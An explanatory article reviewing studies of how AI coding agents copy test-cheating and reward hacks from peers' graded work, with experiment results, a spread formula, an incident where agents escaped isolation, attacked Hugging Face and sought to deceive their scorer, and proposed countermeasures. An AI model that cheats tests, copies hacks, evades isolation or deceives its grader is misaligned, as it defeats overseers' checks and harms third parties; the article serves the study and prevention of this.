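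A better test would vary how likely the grader is to check something and how much it deducts. Suppose single quotation marks are slightly easier for the model to produce, which is worth half a point to it, but the grader prefers double ones. One copy of the model learns that the grader checks nine tasks in ten and deducts 1 point, a second learns that it checks one in ten and deducts 9 points, and a third learns that it checks one in ten and deducts 1 point. The expected deductions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 points. A model that maximises its expected score, counting the half point for ease, should use double quotation marks in the first two cases and single ones in the third. A model that simply follows the grader's preference would use double quotation marks in all three.

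## How deployed agents respond to each other's graded work

When a grader accepts bad work by mistake, teammates that copy accepted work can copy the bad example, and teammates that aim for acceptance can learn an easy way to get it. Vaid measured these effects in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 coding agents, most of which ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

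Each agent was given a programming problem in which one visible test contained a mistake that made every correct solution fail. The instructions forbade code that gets around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents could run the visible tests before submitting. An automatic check accepted only submissions that passed those tests, so it rejected both honest solutions and honest reports. Cheating here means submitting forbidden code that passes the visible tests.

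Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams with a shared file of graded submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Differences between the problems may explain part of this gap. Each file held entries from the team's own earlier rounds, so a file with only honest work may belong to a team whose problem was hard to cheat on.

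Planted files avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides which agents see a cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat in a planted file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because agents also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, though they had seen no cheat. Among team agents who had an empty file and did not read the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

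### Counts, labels and rejections

Whether any cheat had been accepted mattered much more than how many had. The first accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while two more raised it only to 94% and 68%. Majority copying doesn't explain this well, and it also fails in an experiment where the file listed six teammates without labels and only one had cheated. A majority copier would have followed the five honest teammates, but 61 of 80 agents cheated.

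Copying the successful fits the agents' behaviour better. The odds of copying the same code were about 22 times as high when it was labelled "accepted" as when it was labelled "rejected", had no label, or carried a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. But most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", which an agent that copies only successful work should not do.

An agent that avoids observed failures should not copy a cheat it has seen rejected. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 cheated. It is hard to say how many of the 59 were copying, since many agents in other experiments cheated without seeing an example.

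Failure avoidance may explain why 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, while none cheated when they saw an empty file. The agents may have dropped the honest approach because it had failed six times. They may also have inferred that no honest solution could pass, which is a sound conclusion after six failures on the same test.

### Networks and warnings

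In another experiment, Vaid removed the labels and arranged agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

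After the first exposures, chance no longer decided who had a cheating neighbour, so the 44% and the 2% also reflect differences between problems and parts of the network. A planted agent also cheated on the second problem, but all 3,055 agents there followed the rule, so seeing a cheat does not always lead agents to cheat.

When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams without labels, a single warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. With one cheater among six teammates, a first warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

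Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Placement may also matter. When an honest agent left a note in the file, above its own code, copying barely changed, at 78 of 84 with the note and 81 of 84 without it.

### Permission, method or expected success

There are at least three ways to read these results. The first is that the accepted label may tell agents that the team tolerates the cheat. Agents often gave this reason themselves, for example that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect when someone had told the model that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without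 a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the label itself may have added little. This reading also doesn't easily explain why most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

Alternatively, the file may matter only because it supplies a method. Every correct solution failed, and a teammate's cheat showed agents code that passed. This would explain why rejected and unlabelled cheats spread. It doesn't explain why the sentence about acceptance led 30 of 68 agents who had seen no method to cheat, or why the label made so much difference when the code was the same.

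The third reading is that agents update their estimate of what will be accepted and choose accordingly. It accounts for the sentence and for the accepted label. It can even account for copying rejected work, because honest code always failed the automatic check, so an agent that cares only about acceptance loses nothing by trying the cheat. Warnings are harder to explain this way because they don't change which code passes. A note in the file admitting that the test was faulty doesn't change this either, yet it cut cheating from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Agents may have taken the note as a sign of a later inspection. It would still be hard to explain why they copied an accepted cheat in all 84 cases when the file presented it as a teammate's work, but in 72 of 84 when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt, since both are equally good evidence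 of what passes.

None of the readings explains everything, and agents may well respond to all three kinds of information. Two more conditions would help separate the readings. In one, the file would record that a teammate broke the rule and the system accepted the work, but would leave out the code. Cheating should rise if permission drives copying, but not if agents need a method. In the other, the file would include the accepted code, but the prompt would include a notice that new hidden tests will determine acceptance from now on. An agent that uses the file to judge what will pass should stop using the cheat, while one that merely follows the old label or the example should continue.

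### Spread from agents that learned to cheat in training

Vaid's agents were ordinary released models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started instead with small models that had learned to fool a test program during reinforcement learning. They showed these models' passing submissions to 14 other models, which then worked on different problems. A second, stricter check identified submissions that had passed only by manipulating the tests.

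Even models much stronger than the source adopted the trick. After reading five submissions from a source with 14 billion parameters, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 74% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%. A second source's trick looked less like a normal part of a software project, and Claude used it in only 15% of its submissions and Gemini in 28%. Whether models copy a trick therefore depends on how it looks as well as on whether it passed.

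Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for whether a rare hack will spread when agents keep learning from each other's passing work. The local propagation factor is

R = kθ₁/u₀

where k is the number of passing submissions each agent reads, θ₁ is the chance that it produces a hack after seeing exactly one hacked example among them, and u₀ is the chance that it passes when it has seen none. If a small share x of the submissions are hacks, an agent sees one with probability of about kx. Hacks then come from about kθ₁x of all attempts, while about u₀ of attempts produce ordinary passes, so the next agents face a hacked share of about Rx. The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

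Suppose each agent reads five submissions and copies a single hack 10% of the time. If agents pass honestly in 80% of attempts, R is 0.625 and the hack dies out. If they pass honestly in 40%, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads, although the agents are no more willing to copy. Hu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of problems, honest passes generally diluted the hacks. On hard problems, the hacks persisted in several chains of agents after the source had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one trick became more common, and code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass and dilute the cheats.

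The two studies rank models differently. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Hu and colleagues' first test, GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a hack, while Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most. The studies shared no target models, so both rankings can be correct. The Claude models in Hu and colleagues' data also differed greatly from one another, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave. With five examples from the first source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 4% of submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 16%.

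The tasks differed too. Vaid's instructions stated the rule and offered reporting the fault as a permitted alternative. Hu and colleagues point out that a low copying rate may mean a model couldn't recognise or implement the trick. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time.

GPT-5.5's resistance also weakened when it could try again. In later attempts, it produced a hack for 15% of the problems it had failed at first after reading three examples, and for 25% after reading ten. Such a delayed response could come from an agent that compares its remaining options or from a simple rule like win-stay, lose-shift.

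Hacks also spread without any example code. When a source acted as the planner, Llama 3.3 70B hacked in 16% of tasks when given a single attempt, and in 41% when both agents could revise their work. It never hacked with an ordinary planner. Following a plan differs somewhat from copying a peer, though, because a coder may treat the plan as an instruction.

In another experiment, a coordinating model assigned each task to one of four coders based on their past submissions and pass records. Several coordinators chose the hacking coder more often than an untainted version of the same model. They treated its passes as evidence of skill, so the hack brought that coder more work even though the coordinators didn't adopt it themselves.

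### Acting alike without copying

Agents can change in a group without copying any particular action. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play three-player versions of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave them personality questionnaires before and after. The share of Machiavellian statements that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with rose by 36 percentage points after it played with one malicious and one benevolent player. It rose by only 6 points after the model played with two ordinary players, which was not statistically significant.

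The results varied widely across the four models. DeepSeek V3.2 also moved in an antisocial direction, but Qwen2.5 72B became less Machiavellian, and gpt-oss-120b became more willing to cooperate with other AIs. DeepSeek changed even when all three players had the same ordinary instructions, so the change didn't require a malicious peer. The questionnaires show a change in how the models describe themselves, but not whether a model had started to copy the others' moves.

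Agents may also act alike without copying each other, because they are built the same way and have similar information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Their identical weights and nearly identical information are enough to explain the match, but an observer who saw only the 18 names might have inferred that the agents had copied each other.

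In the largest known case of agents acting together, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly.

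The agents had reasons to join besides copying the majority, and these could also explain such a high rate. About 95% of those involved ran the same internal OpenAI model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wrote that the research on the board would be useful to everyone and that they wanted to help their "peers". They also sent one another requests and assignments, which the recipients may have taken as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

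The investigators could sometimes tell copying from parallel invention because they had the agents' transcripts and could see what each one had read. Two agents had the idea of creating a personal mailbox on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes the second didn't get it from the first. Hours later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

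The agents were mainly interested in how the scorer worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for obtaining an answer in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and that an answer the agents had already worked out would have passed. Acting on this false belief about the scorer fits the earlier definition of reward-seeking better than it fits a habit of repeating whatever had earned reward.

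One agent seems, from its reasoning, to have compared expected outcomes. It abandoned an experiment it had prepared on the scorer after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. Other agents ran experiments that could make them fail, so that the group would learn something. An agent that cares only about its own score wouldn't normally do this, although some of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of passing. The caution about stated reasoning applies here too. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

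### Changing the record or the grader

Developers often won't know whether their agents follow cues or pursue scores. Some measures should help in both cases.

| Measure | If agents follow cues | If agents pursue scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accept work only after hidden tests | Removes accepted cheats from the record | Removes the gain from known cheats |
| Accept honest reports of a faulty test | Adds good examples to the record | Makes honesty pay |
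| Review work before delivery | Stops some cheats from leaving the team | Stops some cheats, and lowers the gain if rejection costs the agent reward |
| Remove cheating code from the record | Removes the example | Helps only until agents find their own |
| Post warnings | Adds a competing cue | Helps if agents expect an inspection |

The case for repairing the grader rests mainly on training experiments. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model learned from an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. When half the answers it accepted at the start were wrong, training raised the acceptance rate while correctness fell. When a tenth were wrong, both rose on average. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, with a stronger one that agreed on 92%. The stronger grader reduced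 reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

These results show what happens when a model is trained on graders' scores. For deployed agents with fixed weights, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments did not test this directly, but the effect of accepted labels suggests that it would help. A better grader makes cheating harder but doesn't change the agent's goal, so an agent that pursues scores may still look for flaws in the hidden tests.

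The evidence for accepting honest reports is only indirect. In Vaid's teams, honest agents appeared in the record as failures, and six such teammates were enough to produce some cheating. If graders also accepted reports of faulty tests, an agent that copies successful work and an agent that values acceptance would both have an honest option.

If the grader has already accepted a cheat, developers can tell other agents that the acceptance was reversed. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. It is unclear which part of the line reduced copying. News of the penalty may have contributed, since in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* what happened to a peer also affected whether purchasing agents followed a rule.

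Deleting the code may do more than relabelling it, because so many agents copied rejected cheats. Vaid leaves this to future research. In a related experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases when they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task could therefore limit the spread, although notes that describe a cheat can still pass it on.

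Warnings are easy to add and have experimental support, but they need to arrive before the system accepts the cheat. Repeating the agent's original instructions is less promising. In Chang and colleagues' games, Llama's Machiavellian answers rose by 45 percentage points when the system prompt was repeated at every turn, compared with 36 points when it wasn't. That prompt described the model as a competitive game player, so repeating it may have encouraged competition. Adding statements of the model's own initial traits, such as valuing kindness, reduced the rise to 4 points. But these statements came from the same collection as the questionnaires, so the models may partly have repeated what they had just read. General instructions to resist peers also make models reject good advice, as described earlier.

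A separate reviewer can block a bad submission whatever the agent's motive. Every reviewing model that Hu and colleagues tested reduced the number of hacks that reached the user, and some let almost none through. But even the strictest reviewers also rejected genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they saw that the original test had passed, so developers should hide that result from them. Asking coders to review their own work also helped, but most still produced some hacks. Review alone doesn't stop other agents from copying work they have seen, so blocked work should stay out of the shared file.

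### Testing agents together

A model that cheats in 7% of cases when working alone, but in almost every case after seeing an accepted cheat, will look safe in a test without peers. Developers therefore need to test agents with a shared record that includes other agents' graded work, some of it bad. They should also let agents retry after a failure, since GPT-5.5's hacks appeared mainly on retries.

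*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds deliberate loopholes to text games for one or several players, so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. Developers could extend these games by varying the record of peers' work and the grader separately, which would help show whether a model responds to its peers, its score or both.

Group tests can also show whether a team listens to a lone warning. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. A team may therefore ignore the one member that has noticed a faulty test, even if every member would recognise the fault when working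 alone with the same evidence.

Tests should cover several problems and combine different models. Vaid's networks produced widespread cheating on one problem and none on another, so testing on a single problem can be very misleading. A team built from one model may also fail all at once for reasons other than influence. Comparing the team with the same number of isolated agents would show how much of the shared behaviour comes from contact.

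Developers should also check that agents can pass their tests honestly. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. If a test includes impossible tasks on purpose, it should let agents report them as impossible and score that answer as correct.
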